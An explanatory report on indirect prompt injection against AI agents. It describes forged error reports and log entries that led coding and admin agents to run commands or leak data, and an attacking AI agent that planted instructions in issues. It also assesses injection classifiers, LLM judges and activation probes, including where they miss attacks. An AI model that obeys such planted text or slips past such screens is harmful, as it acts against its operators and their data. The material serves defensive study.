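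A company that uses Cloudflare is vulnerable to this attack only if it has also given an agent access to the logs and permission to change settings. Infosecurity Magazine's opening claim that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable appears to rest on how many of them use the platforms, since the article gives 42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog. The six Fortune 500 companies that Tenet identified are a much better guide to what it found, though others may have similar setups that are not visible from outside.

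Tenet told Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare about the attacks in June. In a statement quoted by SC Media, its researchers said that everything had been reported "and, where fixable, fixed before this talk". They also said that the pattern common to the attacks is part of how the systems are designed, and that the platforms acknowledge they cannot fix it at their end. This is Tenet's account of the platforms' position, and it does not establish what Cloudflare or Datadog changed.

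Anthropic did fix a separate flaw that Tenet presented at the same conference. A poisoned document could get data out of the Claude Desktop application by exploiting an error in how its sandbox checked network access. Anthropic could correct that check without solving prompt injection.

### Should the data service or the agent's maker act?

Sentry called the problem "technically not defensible" on its side. Hyrax's *Agentjacking* (2026), a post by a company that sells code review, reports that Sentry also pointed to the software (middleware) that model makers run between the data and the model to deal with such attacks. VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* notes that Sentry describes its MCP server as intended for coding agents with a human in the loop, which implies that someone should already be checking the agent's commands.

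Sentry has a good case, at least on how it accepts error reports. It cannot require a secret key, because a key inside a public web page isn't secret. It also can't easily judge reports by their content, because real errors contain code fragments, file names and suggested commands. A strict filter would discard some of the reports that customers pay Sentry to collect.

Tenet agrees with some of this. Its post attributes the flaw to "a limitation of the models themselves", which cannot reliably separate data from instructions. Sternberg told TechSpective that he does not dispute Sentry's reason but does not accept that it relieves anyone of responsibility. Sentry cannot see what happens in a customer's agent after the data leaves its servers, and Anthropic knows too little about a customer's business to tell a legitimate package installation from a malicious one. Sternberg compares this with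 the early years of cloud computing, when the industry took a long time to agree which security tasks belonged to the provider and which to the customer.

The Next Web's *Agentjacking* is harsher and describes Sentry's filter as treating the symptom. That is a fair description of the filter, but Sentry also controls how its MCP server presents errors to agents. The attack relied on a forged remedy that looked just like Sentry's own guidance, so Sentry could visibly separate the sender's text from its own. This would not fully solve the problem, because the agents ran the command even after Tenet told them to distrust tool output, and marking untrusted text barely changed the results for Gemma in the experiments by Dhouib and colleagues. It would at least give a developer who looked at the error report a chance of spotting the forgery.

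### How the fixes compare

Google and Docker released fixes within eleven weeks, while Sentry, Cloudflare and Datadog, according to Tenet, hold that the underlying problem is not theirs to solve. Much of this difference is probably due to who controls the assistant. Google and Docker each own both the assistant and the software around it, so they could change what happened after the model had read the planted text. The other three supply data to agents that other companies make.

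Google's fix only changes how links are displayed. It uses ordinary code to control the display, so it works the same way however persuasive the planted text is. The text still reaches Gemini and could lead it to give a false explanation of a fault. An administrator could also copy the written-out address into a browser, although the address is now visible.

Docker's confirmation step covers much more because it applies to every MCP tool call, including those that only read data, whatever the model's reason for making the call. Microsoft's Azure agent runs read commands immediately, but the theft of data through a read-only Ask Gordon is a reason not to treat such calls as harmless. The weakness of Docker's step is that it relies on the person to notice when a request is wrong.

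Sentry's filter is the weakest of these changes. It blocks forged reports that contain one specific piece of text, which may have been useful while Tenet's test text was in circulation, but it doesn't protect against a different forgery. Sentry applies the filter for all its customers, so they benefit without having to do anything.

If the platforms change nothing, protection depends on the agent's maker and the company that uses it. Tenet has released a free tool, agent-jackstop, that tightens the settings of Cursor and Claude Code. It blocks outgoing network connections by default, requires a person to approve every command, and prevents the agent's processes from reading credentials. It also includes an instruction for the agent to treat tool output as untrusted. That measure failed in Tenet's tests, but the other three do not depend on the model's judgement.

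Tenet's advice partly contradicts its marketing. In the title of its June post, the firm claims that "nothing catches" the attack, and it argues that existing security tools register only authorised actions. Yet in August, Infosecurity Magazine reports, Tenet advised companies to deny outgoing connections by default, saying this alone stops both the attacker's download and the data leak. Many companies could do that with controls they already own. Denying connections by default would not have prevented the Cloudflare attack, because the agent used a connection it needed for its work, but removing the agent's permission to change settings would have.

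The firm's researchers consider such measures insufficient. They told SC Media that the real fix is to monitor what an agent is about to do and use a kill switch to stop it before it acts. Tenet Security sells a product of this kind. The idea is sound in principle, and Docker's gateway shows what can happen when nothing checks a tool call, but none of the four cases tests how well automated monitoring would have worked.

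One of Tenet's recommendations is too strict for administration. Tenet advises companies never to let data an agent reads become an instruction it runs, but an assistant under that rule could not follow a runbook. Sternberg's more practical advice, given to TechSpective, is that companies should find out where their agents operate and which of the agents' tools bring in outside text, and examine those tools first.

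### Attacks outside the laboratory

At least one well-described attempt came from someone other than a security researcher, and it failed. *When an AI agent came knocking*, a post by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper on Datadog's company blog, describes an AI agent called hackerbot-claw that attacked Datadog's public code repositories, mostly by trying to slip in malicious code. In February 2026 it also tried prompt injection by filing two issues with planted instructions. Issues are problem reports and requests that anyone can file, and Datadog used Claude to sort them.

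According to *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026), sysdesign-wiki's summary of the post, the instructions asked Claude to relabel every issue, edit the code-ownership file in the attacker's favour, and send a story to the company's chat system. Claude identified the issue as malicious and carried on sorting. This is good evidence that attackers are trying the technique on working systems, but weaker evidence that models can resist it, because Claude's reply indicates that the planted text openly told it to ignore its instructions. Tenet's forgeries, by contrast, contained a plausible remedy for a fault that the agent had been asked to fix.

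All the reported GhostJacking attacks were controlled laboratory tests, according to PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*. Tenable's phishing link likewise reached only a mock victim.

Agentjacking is harder to classify, because Tenet's package ran on machines at real companies although no criminal was involved. In June, CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New "Agentjacking" Attack* reported that it was unclear whether anyone else had used the method. One website, Tech Jacks Solutions, refers to "active exploitation" up to 21 June, which conflicts with CPO Magazine's more cautious account, though Tenet's own campaign could have given the same impression. Hackread's *Agentjacking* dates the end of Tenet's validation period to 17 June, so for the first half of the month, forged error reports from a security company were triggering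 commands on other companies' machines.

Few criminal cases have been confirmed, but that is only mildly reassuring. An agent that follows planted text uses its owner's account and permitted tools, so the company's records may show what looks like a routine repair. To discover the attack, an investigator would have to trace the agent's action back to the log entry or error report that prompted it. That requires a record of what the agent read as well as what it did.

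## How does a classifier screen what the assistant reads?

Suppose an input screen checks the online shop's error log. The assistant has fetched the latest 300 lines, one of which contains the outsider's sentence recommending a restart. The lines total 48,000 characters, or about 12,000 tokens at a typical four characters per token. The screen has to find that line among 299 harmless ones, many of which contain error messages, file names and suggested fixes.

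### From log to verdict

Many classifiers accept only short texts, so the screen starts by splitting the log. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes a free classifier that reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and recommends scanning the segments of a longer text in parallel. The shop's log would make 24 segments. A cut can fall mid-sentence, so some screens let the segments overlap. Another small classifier, *prompt guard 68m*, reads 1,024 tokens at a time and starts a new segment every 768.

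The classifier then scores each segment. In the examples from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001 and an order to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000. To get one verdict for the whole log, a screen can keep the highest of the 24 scores. An average would work badly because 23 low scores would offset one high score.

Keeping the highest segment score makes false alarms more likely in long texts. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, it will flag 21% of harmless 24-segment logs (1 − 0.99^24). To flag only 1% of such logs, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.04% per segment. A false-positive rate measured on short texts is therefore a poor guide to the rate on logs.

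Next, the screen compares the score with the threshold. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, a version of Meta's classifier adapted for systems that retrieve documents, uses a threshold of 0.9808. Its developers chose that value to keep the false positive rate at or below 2% on their own data, and they warn that the rate may be higher on different data. Google's filter has three settings instead of a numeric threshold. "High" flags only near-certain attacks, and "Low and above" flags anything slightly suspicious.

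The operator also has to decide what happens if the screen fails. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* documents a gateway that blocks the request by default when Microsoft's filter returns an error or takes too long. This default is awkward for an administration assistant, because the outage it has to investigate may also have taken down the filter.

### Small text classifiers

Prompt Guard 2 is a small language model that Meta fine-tuned to classify text as "benign" or "malicious". The larger of its two versions is based on mDeBERTa, a multilingual model by Microsoft, and has a core of 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). By comparison, Gemma-4-12B, the small open model in the RAISED experiments, has about 12 billion.

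Meta trained the classifier on harmless web text, ordinary requests to language models, and published collections of injections and jailbreaks. Meta also added synthetic injections and attacks that testers had tried on earlier versions. The training penalises overconfident scores on harmless examples, so the classifier relies less on their peculiarities. Meta credits this change with raising the detection rate from 21.2% to 97.5% at a 1% false-positive rate. That test used English jailbreaks typed directly by users, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier detects injections in logs.

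The classifier's main attractions are its speed and low price. It takes 92 milliseconds to screen a segment on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and a smaller version with 22 million parameters takes 19. Groq's *Prompt Guard 2 86M* lists the larger version as an online service at $0.04 per million tokens. At that price, screening about 2,000 of the shop's logs would cost a dollar.

The classifier's definition of an attack determines what it misses. Prompt Guard 2 flags text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first version had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. The outsider's sentence in the shop's log recommends a restart without trying to override any instructions, so a classifier that works as Meta intended could let it through. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang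 and colleagues, 2026) tested the classifier on tool outputs with injections tied to the agent's work. The classifier missed between 70% and 100% of them, depending on the subject area, and raised almost no false alarms.

Meta advises developers to fine-tune the classifier on data from their own application. This would probably help with logs, but the operator would need labelled examples of attacks on logs, and few companies have many of those.

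### LLM judges

A restart instruction may be legitimate in one task and suspicious in another, so it helps to know what the administrator asked for. An LLM judge, which is a second language model, can take this into account. The application sends it the administrator's request, the tool output and a written description of what counts as an injection, and asks whether the output contains one. For the shop, the description might include a rule that text in a requested web address is never a source of advice.

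A judge needs no training examples of its own because it relies on what the model has already learned. A developer can change the policy by rewriting the description, whereas a small classifier would need retraining. A judge can also give a reason for its verdict, which helps an administrator decide whether a log line is dangerous. However, the stated reason may not be what produced the verdict.

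Judges cost more because a full language model has to read all 12,000 tokens as well as the request. They are also slower, so they often serve as a second check after a fast filter. Jia and colleagues note that early studies found general models had limited effectiveness as detectors without special training. The analysis they cite dates from 2024, and models have improved so much since then that it is weak evidence about current judges.

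A more lasting problem is that a judge is also a language model, so the attacker's text can steer it. This does less damage than steering the assistant, since a judge normally has no tools and can only return a wrong verdict. But if the judge and the assistant are the same model, the same false explanation is likely to mislead both.

DataSentinel, one of the detectors Jia and colleagues tested in AlignSentinel, uses this weakness to detect injections. It instructs a language model to repeat a secret key, then adds the tool output after that instruction. If the key is missing from the reply, something in the tool output has probably diverted the model. Unlike a judge that has the user's request, this method cannot distinguish instructions that belong to the task from those that don't. Its false-positive rate in the tests varied from 0% in shopping to 48% in entertainment.

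### Probes on the model's activations

A probe uses calculations that the assistant's model makes anyway. As a language model reads its context, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state or activations, for each token. A probe uses one of these lists to compute the probability that the context contains an injection.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, tested a very simple kind. Their probe reads the hidden state h just before the model writes its first token in reply to a tool output. It multiplies each number in h by a learned weight and adds up the results:

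p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers trained w and b on recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark. They labelled a case positive if the latest tool output contained an injection, whether or not the model obeyed it.

The researchers trained the probes on eight combinations of task area, attack and developer's instructions, and tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen injected case higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. For eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979. These figures are slightly inflated, because for each model the researchers reported the result from the layer that did best on the test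 cases.

An operator also needs to know how many injections a probe catches at an acceptable false-positive rate, which AUROC does not determine. Of two probes with an AUROC of 0.95, one could detect 95% of injections without a single false alarm, while the other could detect none at a 1% false-positive rate because it ranks 5% of the clean cases above every injection.

Running a probe adds almost no computation to running the assistant, and the probe can take account of the user's request because the request is in the same context. Training a probe also needs little data. A probe on the model Qwen3-8B scored 0.909 with only 256 examples. With a small training set, however, a probe can learn features peculiar to those examples instead of signs of injection. Dong and colleagues found a large gap between training and test results with few examples, which narrowed as they added more.

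The main practical obstacle is access to the model's activations. A company that runs an open model can read them, but a customer who rents a closed model through an online service normally cannot and has to rely on the provider. Dong and colleagues found a possible way round this. They ran Qwen3-8B on the recorded runs of other models, and a probe on its activations did about as well as probes on those models' own activations. However, the probe is then a separate screen, which requires running an 8-billion-parameter model on everything the assistant reads.

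The probes also scored highly on injections that an automated attacker had rewritten until they worked, with an AUROC of 0.999 for Qwen3-8B. The model followed these injections even though its activations clearly distinguished the injected text. The attacker didn't try to lower the probe's score, so the result doesn't show how well a probe would detect injections from someone who knew it was there.

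### Classifiers that compare an instruction with the task

A screen that flagged every instruction would also flag runbooks. AlignSentinel tries to avoid this by sorting tool outputs into three classes. In the shop, they might look like this:

- Misaligned instruction: the text tries to replace the user's task, for example by telling the assistant to send a customer list to an outside address.
- Aligned instruction: the text supports the task, for example by naming the setting that controls the failing service.
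- No instruction: the text only gives information, such as the time and address of a failed request.

Only the first class counts as an attack.

AlignSentinel bases its decision on attention. When a language model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much the earlier token contributes to the result. Each layer has several heads, each with its own set of weights. Jia and colleagues found that tokens in a misaligned instruction tend to put less weight on the user's request than tokens in harmless text do.

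For every pair of a token i in the tool output and a token j in the request, AlignSentinel collects the weights from all layers and heads into a list, z_ij. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models tested, this list has 1,024 numbers. The simpler variant averages the lists over all pairs:

z̄ = (1 / (|x| · |s|)) Σ z_ij

where |x| and |s| are the numbers of tokens in the tool output and the request. A small neural network then turns z̄ into probabilities for the three classes. The better variant first passes each z_ij through a small network and averages afterwards, so it loses less detail. It also does far more work. With a request of 20 tokens, the shop's log would produce 240,000 pairs. Like a probe, AlignSentinel needs access to the inside of a model.

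Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the training and test data. The data cover 80 imaginary agents in eight areas, including coding, shopping and messaging, with about 400 tool outputs for each agent. They trained on eight agents in each area and tested on the other two. On average across the areas, the better variant missed 2% to 3% of the misaligned instructions, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless outputs. In most of its other mistakes, it confused the two harmless classes with each other, which does no damage.

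Comparing instructions with the task explains only part of this success. Jia and colleagues also trained an ordinary text classifier on the same data, without the user's request or any attention weights. It missed no injections in five of the eight areas and at most 17% in the others, with no more than 3% false positives. Merging AlignSentinel's two harmless classes also made little difference. The largest effect was in teaching, where false positives rose from 1% to 4%. Much of the benefit seems to have come from training on examples that include harmless instructions, which a developer could do with a much cheaper classifier.

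AlignSentinel did somewhat worse on attacks from another benchmark, OpenPromptInjection. Its false-positive rate was 0% with Qwen3-8B but 6% with Llama, which would be too high for an assistant that reads dozens of tool outputs per task.

For administration, the harder question is what counts as misaligned. The injections in Jia and colleagues' data deliberately lead the agent away from the user's task, but Tenet's forged error reports offered a remedy for the error the developer had asked the agent to fix. The planted command therefore looks aligned with the request, and the classifier might label it as aligned and be correct by its own definition. To detect that the remedy is false, the classifier would need information about who wrote it or whether it would work.

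### What the cloud providers' filters inspect

Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell classifiers for prompt injection, which many companies will consider before building their own. Google's classifier can read the output of Google's logging service directly. Microsoft's can read the output of certain tools. Amazon's examines tool output only if the developer's application submits it.

According to Google Cloud, its filter, Model Armor, can screen requests to tools on Google's MCP servers, the tools' responses, and the errors they return. Google Cloud lists Cloud Logging, Cloud Monitoring and Error Reporting as supported servers, and Model Armor always screens their traffic once a customer enables it. Some other MCP messages, such as lists of available tools, are not screened.

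The sample command in Google's instructions for MCP turns on the filters for malicious links and dangerous content but not the one for prompt injection, so an administrator who copies it has to check that the injection filter is on too. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* explains that the service inspects each text separately and doesn't keep track of the conversation. It therefore can't check whether an instruction in a log fits what the administrator asked for.

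Microsoft's filter, Prompt Shields, can scan tool responses for indirect injections, which Microsoft calls "document attacks". Most of its attack categories describe commands to do things such as create a back door or steal data. False evidence about a fault would not obviously belong to any of the categories.

Microsoft's scanning of tool responses is still in preview. It is limited to agents built with Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service, and the customer has to add it to the agent's settings. Microsoft lists eight kinds of tool that support it, including Azure Functions and browser automation, and warns that the controls have no effect on other tools. MCP servers are not on the list, so a company could turn on the scanning and still have an agent that reads unscreened logs through MCP.

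Developers who build their own assistant can call Prompt Shields directly. Mozilla.ai's guide *Azure Prompt Shields* lists tool outputs among the "documents" an application can submit. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives a limit of 10,000 characters for all the documents in one call, so the shop's log would take at least five calls.

According to AWS, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails normally check the prompt that goes into a model and the text that comes out. Developers can mark part of the prompt for checking, and in AWS's example for prompt attacks, the marked part is the user's input. An application set up this way would check the honest administrator's question but not the log. *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, thenote.app's summary of an AWS post, states that tool data flows outside the area these guardrails protect and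 proposes three additional checkpoints.

AWS also provides ways to check text without calling a model. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes the one most suited to tool output. A developer can call this API at any step of an agent's loop, and it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check. It never blocks anything, so the application must decide what to do with the score.

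### How many flags are false

With a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, a task with 40 harmless tool outputs has a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99^40). To reduce that chance to 1%, the screen would need a false-positive rate of about 0.025% per output.

The classifier's mistakes on real logs are unlikely to be independent, because the same messages keep appearing. If it misjudges one common error message, it may flag that message in ten outputs of one task and in none of the next. At the same average rate of false flags, fewer tasks would be affected, but those tasks would have several each. Such mistakes are also easier to correct, since the operator can find the message and add it to the training data as a harmless example.

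Because attacks are rare, most flags will be false, but some improvements to a screen help much more than others. The table gives the expected results for a million tool outputs, of which 100, or one in 10,000, contain an injection. All the rates are invented:

| Screen | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% detection, 1% false positives | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
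| 100% detection, 1% false positives | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 80% detection, 0.01% false positives | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| First screen, followed by an LLM judge | 72 | 100 | 42% |

With the first screen, only about one flag in 126 is correct. Catching every injection would barely change this, but cutting the false-positive rate to a hundredth of its value would make nearly half of the flags correct.

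In the last row, the judge examines only the outputs that the first screen has flagged, about 10,000 instead of a million. It confirms 90% of the real injections among them and 1% of the false alarms. The combination detects 72% of injections instead of 80%, because the judge rejects some correct flags and never sees the injections that the first screen missed. The calculation also assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the first screen's, which is optimistic because both could easily misclassify an odd but harmless log entry.

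### What to do with a flag

The simplest response is to delete the flagged text from the copy that goes to the model, leaving the stored log intact, and let the assistant continue with the rest. But this can delete too much. Prompt Guard 2 scores a segment of 512 tokens, which is about 13 lines of the shop's log, so a deletion based on its score would remove a dozen harmless lines along with the bad one. Those lines may contain the cause of the fault. If the administrator is investigating an attack, the flagged line may itself be what they are looking for. The application should at least leave a note where the text was, so that neither the assistant nor the administrator mistakes the gap for a period without activity.

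A warning keeps all the data but relies on the model to heed it. Tenet's agents ran the forged command even after an instruction to distrust tool output. Dong and colleagues had much better results with a warning that appears only when their probe's score is high. The application then starts the model's reasoning with a short caution about injections. On difficult AgentDojo settings, this reduced successful attacks from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B, and from 34.6% to zero on the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The timing may explain the difference, because the caution comes right before the model decides what to do. A false flag does little harm, since the assistant can still read everything and continue. But the method requires control over how the model begins its reasoning, which customers of closed models usually lack.

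Stopping the assistant is safer and more disruptive. Microsoft states that when its scan of a tool response detects an injection, the agent stops immediately and does not save the content. This works well when an administrator is there to check the log. But if an agent is handling a memory alert by itself at 3:47 a.m., a false flag would leave the service failing until somebody wakes up. Stopping also lets anyone who can write to the log interrupt the investigation with text that looks like an attack, even if the model would never have followed it.

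Asking a person avoids some of these problems. Microsoft suggests that developers either block unsafe content or escalate it for human review. A reviewer can find information that a text classifier doesn't have, for instance that the suspicious sentence is in a field filled in by website visitors. To do this, the reviewer needs to see the exact text and where it came from. Review requests also have to be rare, because someone who has dismissed 125 false alarms in a row is unlikely to read the next request carefully.

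Operators can find out how many flags to expect before any flag interrupts work. Google Cloud advises customers to start Model Armor in a mode that only records detections, study the results, and switch to blocking later. Microsoft recommends a similar mode, "annotate", to customers with too many false positives, but does not offer it for agents, where the controls always block. With a numerical score like Amazon's, a developer can choose a different response at each level, such as warning the model at a moderate score and pausing for the administrator at a very high one.

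## How accurate are input screens on real tool output?

The best input screens detect most of the injections in simulated tool outputs and raise almost no false alarms. Others, including some popular ones, flag a large share of harmless outputs, or miss nearly every attack once the threshold is strict enough to avoid those false alarms. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen publicly available classifiers and two LLM judges in October and found that a good detection rate on one benchmark does not reliably predict a good rate on another.

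According to WashU's *Model developed in Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*, PIGuard, a classifier that the university's researchers helped develop, took first place in Mozilla.ai's comparison of open-source classifiers. That comparison used e-mail and table tasks from the BIPIA benchmark. In Liu's own tests, PIGuard detected 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo's tool outputs.

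### The three benchmarks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and lists the tool calls that correctly complete each one. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. It also lists the correct tool calls but includes no attacks. AgentDojo presents tool outputs in YAML and τ-bench in JSON, two common formats for records that put a name before each value.

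*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduces the BIPIA benchmark. Each test gives a model a task and a document, such as an e-mail, a table or an answer from a programming forum, with an attack inserted at the start, middle or end of the document. The tests involve no tool calls.

Liu's test data includes no server logs or alerts, so the results are only indirect evidence about administration assistants. But the structured records in AgentDojo and τ-bench are much closer to what such an assistant reads than BIPIA's e-mails are.

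### How Liu labelled the outputs

Liu measured false alarms on tool outputs known to contain no injection. To collect them, Liu ran the correct tool calls from both agent benchmarks without a language model and recorded 339 outputs from AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks. Nobody had planted an injection in the simulated data, so every output was harmless. Production logs may contain unnoticed attacks, so their outputs can't be assumed harmless.

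Liu created the injected outputs by placing one of AgentDojo's stock attacks wherever the benchmark allows one and running the same calls again. Liu counted an output as injected if it differed from its clean version and as harmless if it didn't.

Liu first tried the seemingly simpler method of searching the outputs for the attack's text. But AgentDojo rearranges the line breaks in long text when it formats an output, so the search missed every instance of one multi-line attack and labelled those outputs harmless. A classifier that correctly flagged them would have appeared to raise false alarms.

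τ-bench contains no attacks, so Liu added instructions from InjecAgent to the shop catalogue's product names, which an outside seller might plausibly write. This produced 584 injected outputs.

### Why the test uses a 1% false-positive rate

Because harmless outputs far outnumber injected ones, Liu set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless outputs in the test set, then measured how many injections it detected. Using the same false positive rate allows a fair comparison between classifiers that flag outputs more or less readily. Setting the thresholds on the test set also slightly overstates every classifier's performance, because an operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the traffic.

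Liu measured false alarms separately, at the default threshold of 0.5, and counted a task as stopped if the classifier flagged even one of its harmless outputs. All figures in the table are percentages. Detection rates use the 1% threshold, and the other columns use the default.

| Screen | AgentDojo: harmless outputs flagged | AgentDojo: harmless tasks stopped | AgentDojo: injections detected | τ-bench: harmless outputs flagged | τ-bench: harmless tasks stopped | τ-bench: injections detected | BIPIA: injections detected |
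|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 | 11.0 | 20.9 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 66.9 | 80.3 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 3.1 | 73.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| LLM judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | – | 57.4 | 4.4 | 9.0 | 54.3 | 14.9 |
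| LLM judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | – | – | 55.3 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 78.3 | 8.3 |

### False alarms

At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 would stop 69.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. These tasks average only three or four tool outputs each. An assistant investigating an outage may read ten times as many, and at the same false-positive rate per output it would hardly ever finish.

Flagged outputs can look harmless. PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a two-word confirmation of a password change from AgentDojo's banking tool, even though it was designed partly to reduce false alarms. *InjecGuard* (2024) showed that earlier classifiers flagged harmless sentences just for containing words such as "ignore", and Liu found that the InjecGuard classifier gives the same scores as PIGuard. Reducing errors over trigger words evidently didn't stop the classifier from misjudging short records.

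Liu calculated the stopped tasks without running an agent, but experiments with working agents support the same conclusion. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that a ProtectAI classifier produced too many false positives and made their agent much less useful. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o under attack completed 60.9% of AgentDojo tasks without a defence and 32.0% with an injection detector. Some of that drop comes from correctly stopping attacked tasks, so it overstates the harm from false alarms.

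Attack success rates alone can overstate how well an input screen works. In *AutoDojo* (2026), PIGuard reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's stock attacks to 0.0% on every model tested, but the same experiments showed that defences this effective often prevented a lot of useful work.

Prompt Guard 2 has the opposite profile. It raised almost no false alarms in Liu's test, which is consistent with its results in Dhouib and colleagues' AgentDojo experiments.

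### Detection

At its default threshold, PIGuard detected 73.1% of the injections in AgentDojo but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. Some harmless outputs scored as high as real attacks, so a threshold high enough to let them through reduced detection to 2.1%.

The exact detection rates on AgentDojo are uncertain. Liu's counts imply that the 585 harmless outputs are 195 distinct outputs, each repeated for three stock attacks. One per cent of 585 is just under six, so the threshold depends on the one or two harmless outputs that a classifier scores highest. This probably explains much of the instability in the Llama judge's result, for which Liu gives a 95% interval of 27% to 75%. The large differences between classifiers are more trustworthy. With five other stock attacks, Horizon-Labs detected 87.9% and PIGuard 7.9%.

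Rankings of classifiers by false-positive rate carry over between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, much better than rankings by detection rate. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every pair of classifiers comes in the same order on both benchmarks, −1 if every pair is reversed, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For these two benchmarks, the correlation was 0.67 for false-positive rates, which means that roughly five pairs in six kept their order, and 0.28 for detection rates. The correlation for detection rates between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01.

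With only fifteen classifiers, a correlation of 0.28 could be due to chance or reflect a real but modest relationship. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender did well on both agent benchmarks, but Prismor scored 72.2% on AgentDojo and only 15.2% on τ-bench. Sheltron, the small classifier that reads overlapping segments, scored 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on τ-bench.

A team could therefore learn something about false alarms from a similar agent's data, but not from ordinary prose. ProtectAI v2 flagged 66.9% of τ-bench's tool outputs, but only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business e-mails.

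### What the classifiers had trained on

Liu attributes these differences mainly to the form of the training examples. PIGuard's published training data include 1,116 examples from BIPIA, mostly complete documents of the kind it later had to classify. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu found no attack from the test half in PIGuard's data, so the developers followed normal practice. But both halves come from the same source and appear in the same kinds of documents, so PIGuard scored 95.1% on material similar to its training data.

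A second comparison tests whether training on an attack's wording helps PIGuard detect it inside tool output. PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When Liu put all 62 into τ-bench's product names, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing instructions from its training data and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Training on the instructions gave no advantage in this new setting, but with only nine instructions in the second group, the result is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

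Horizon-Labs had trained on injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched five of its training datasets and found none of the attacks from the three benchmarks, although the search could only find exact copies. Horizon-Labs' high scores on both agent benchmarks are therefore unlikely to come from memorising the attacks.

The form of the examples can't be the whole explanation. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent data, but it detected only a fifth of AgentDojo's injections. Prompt Guard 2 had no such training, according to its documentation, yet it did respectably on both agent benchmarks. Its AgentDojo score may be partly due to the benchmark's stock attacks, which openly give the model orders. The task-related injections in the tests by Jia and colleagues don't do this, and Prompt Guard 2 missed most of them.

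*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides independent evidence that classifiers score higher on familiar data. Fomin trained probes on a collection of 18 datasets. When the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin excluded each dataset from training in turn and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. Another classifier could identify which dataset an example came from 96.6% of the time, so where some datasets contain only attacks and others only harmless examples, a probe could easily score well by recognising the source.

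### What the judges missed

Both judges saw the user's request along with the tool output. They detected more than half of the injections on each agent benchmark but did worse than the best small classifiers. Llama-3.1-8B can't have memorised AgentDojo's attacks, because its training data end six months before the benchmark's release. But both judges are small models from 2024, and a judge based on a current model could do much better.

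Detection on BIPIA depended heavily on the attacker's goal. The Qwen judge detected 69% of code attacks that gather information and 61% of those that change a system, but only 1% of injections that alter the answer to the user's own question. Liu had asked the judges to look for text that tries to make the assistant do something the user did not request. Asking them to look for misleading answers as well might have raised the 1%, probably with more false alarms.

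The weakness at detecting altered answers is worrying for administration assistants. Even these injections were instructions to the model, and Liu didn't test planted false evidence.

Sheltron, a small classifier, became less accurate when Liu gave it the user's request. False positives on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%, and detection on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron accepts such an input, but its documentation doesn't describe this use, so the model may never have been trained for it.

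### What changing the format does

Some false alarms come from formatting. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records and left only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate hardly changed. Sheltron lets the application declare where a text came from. Declaring τ-bench's outputs as tool results instead of "other" reduced Sheltron's false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

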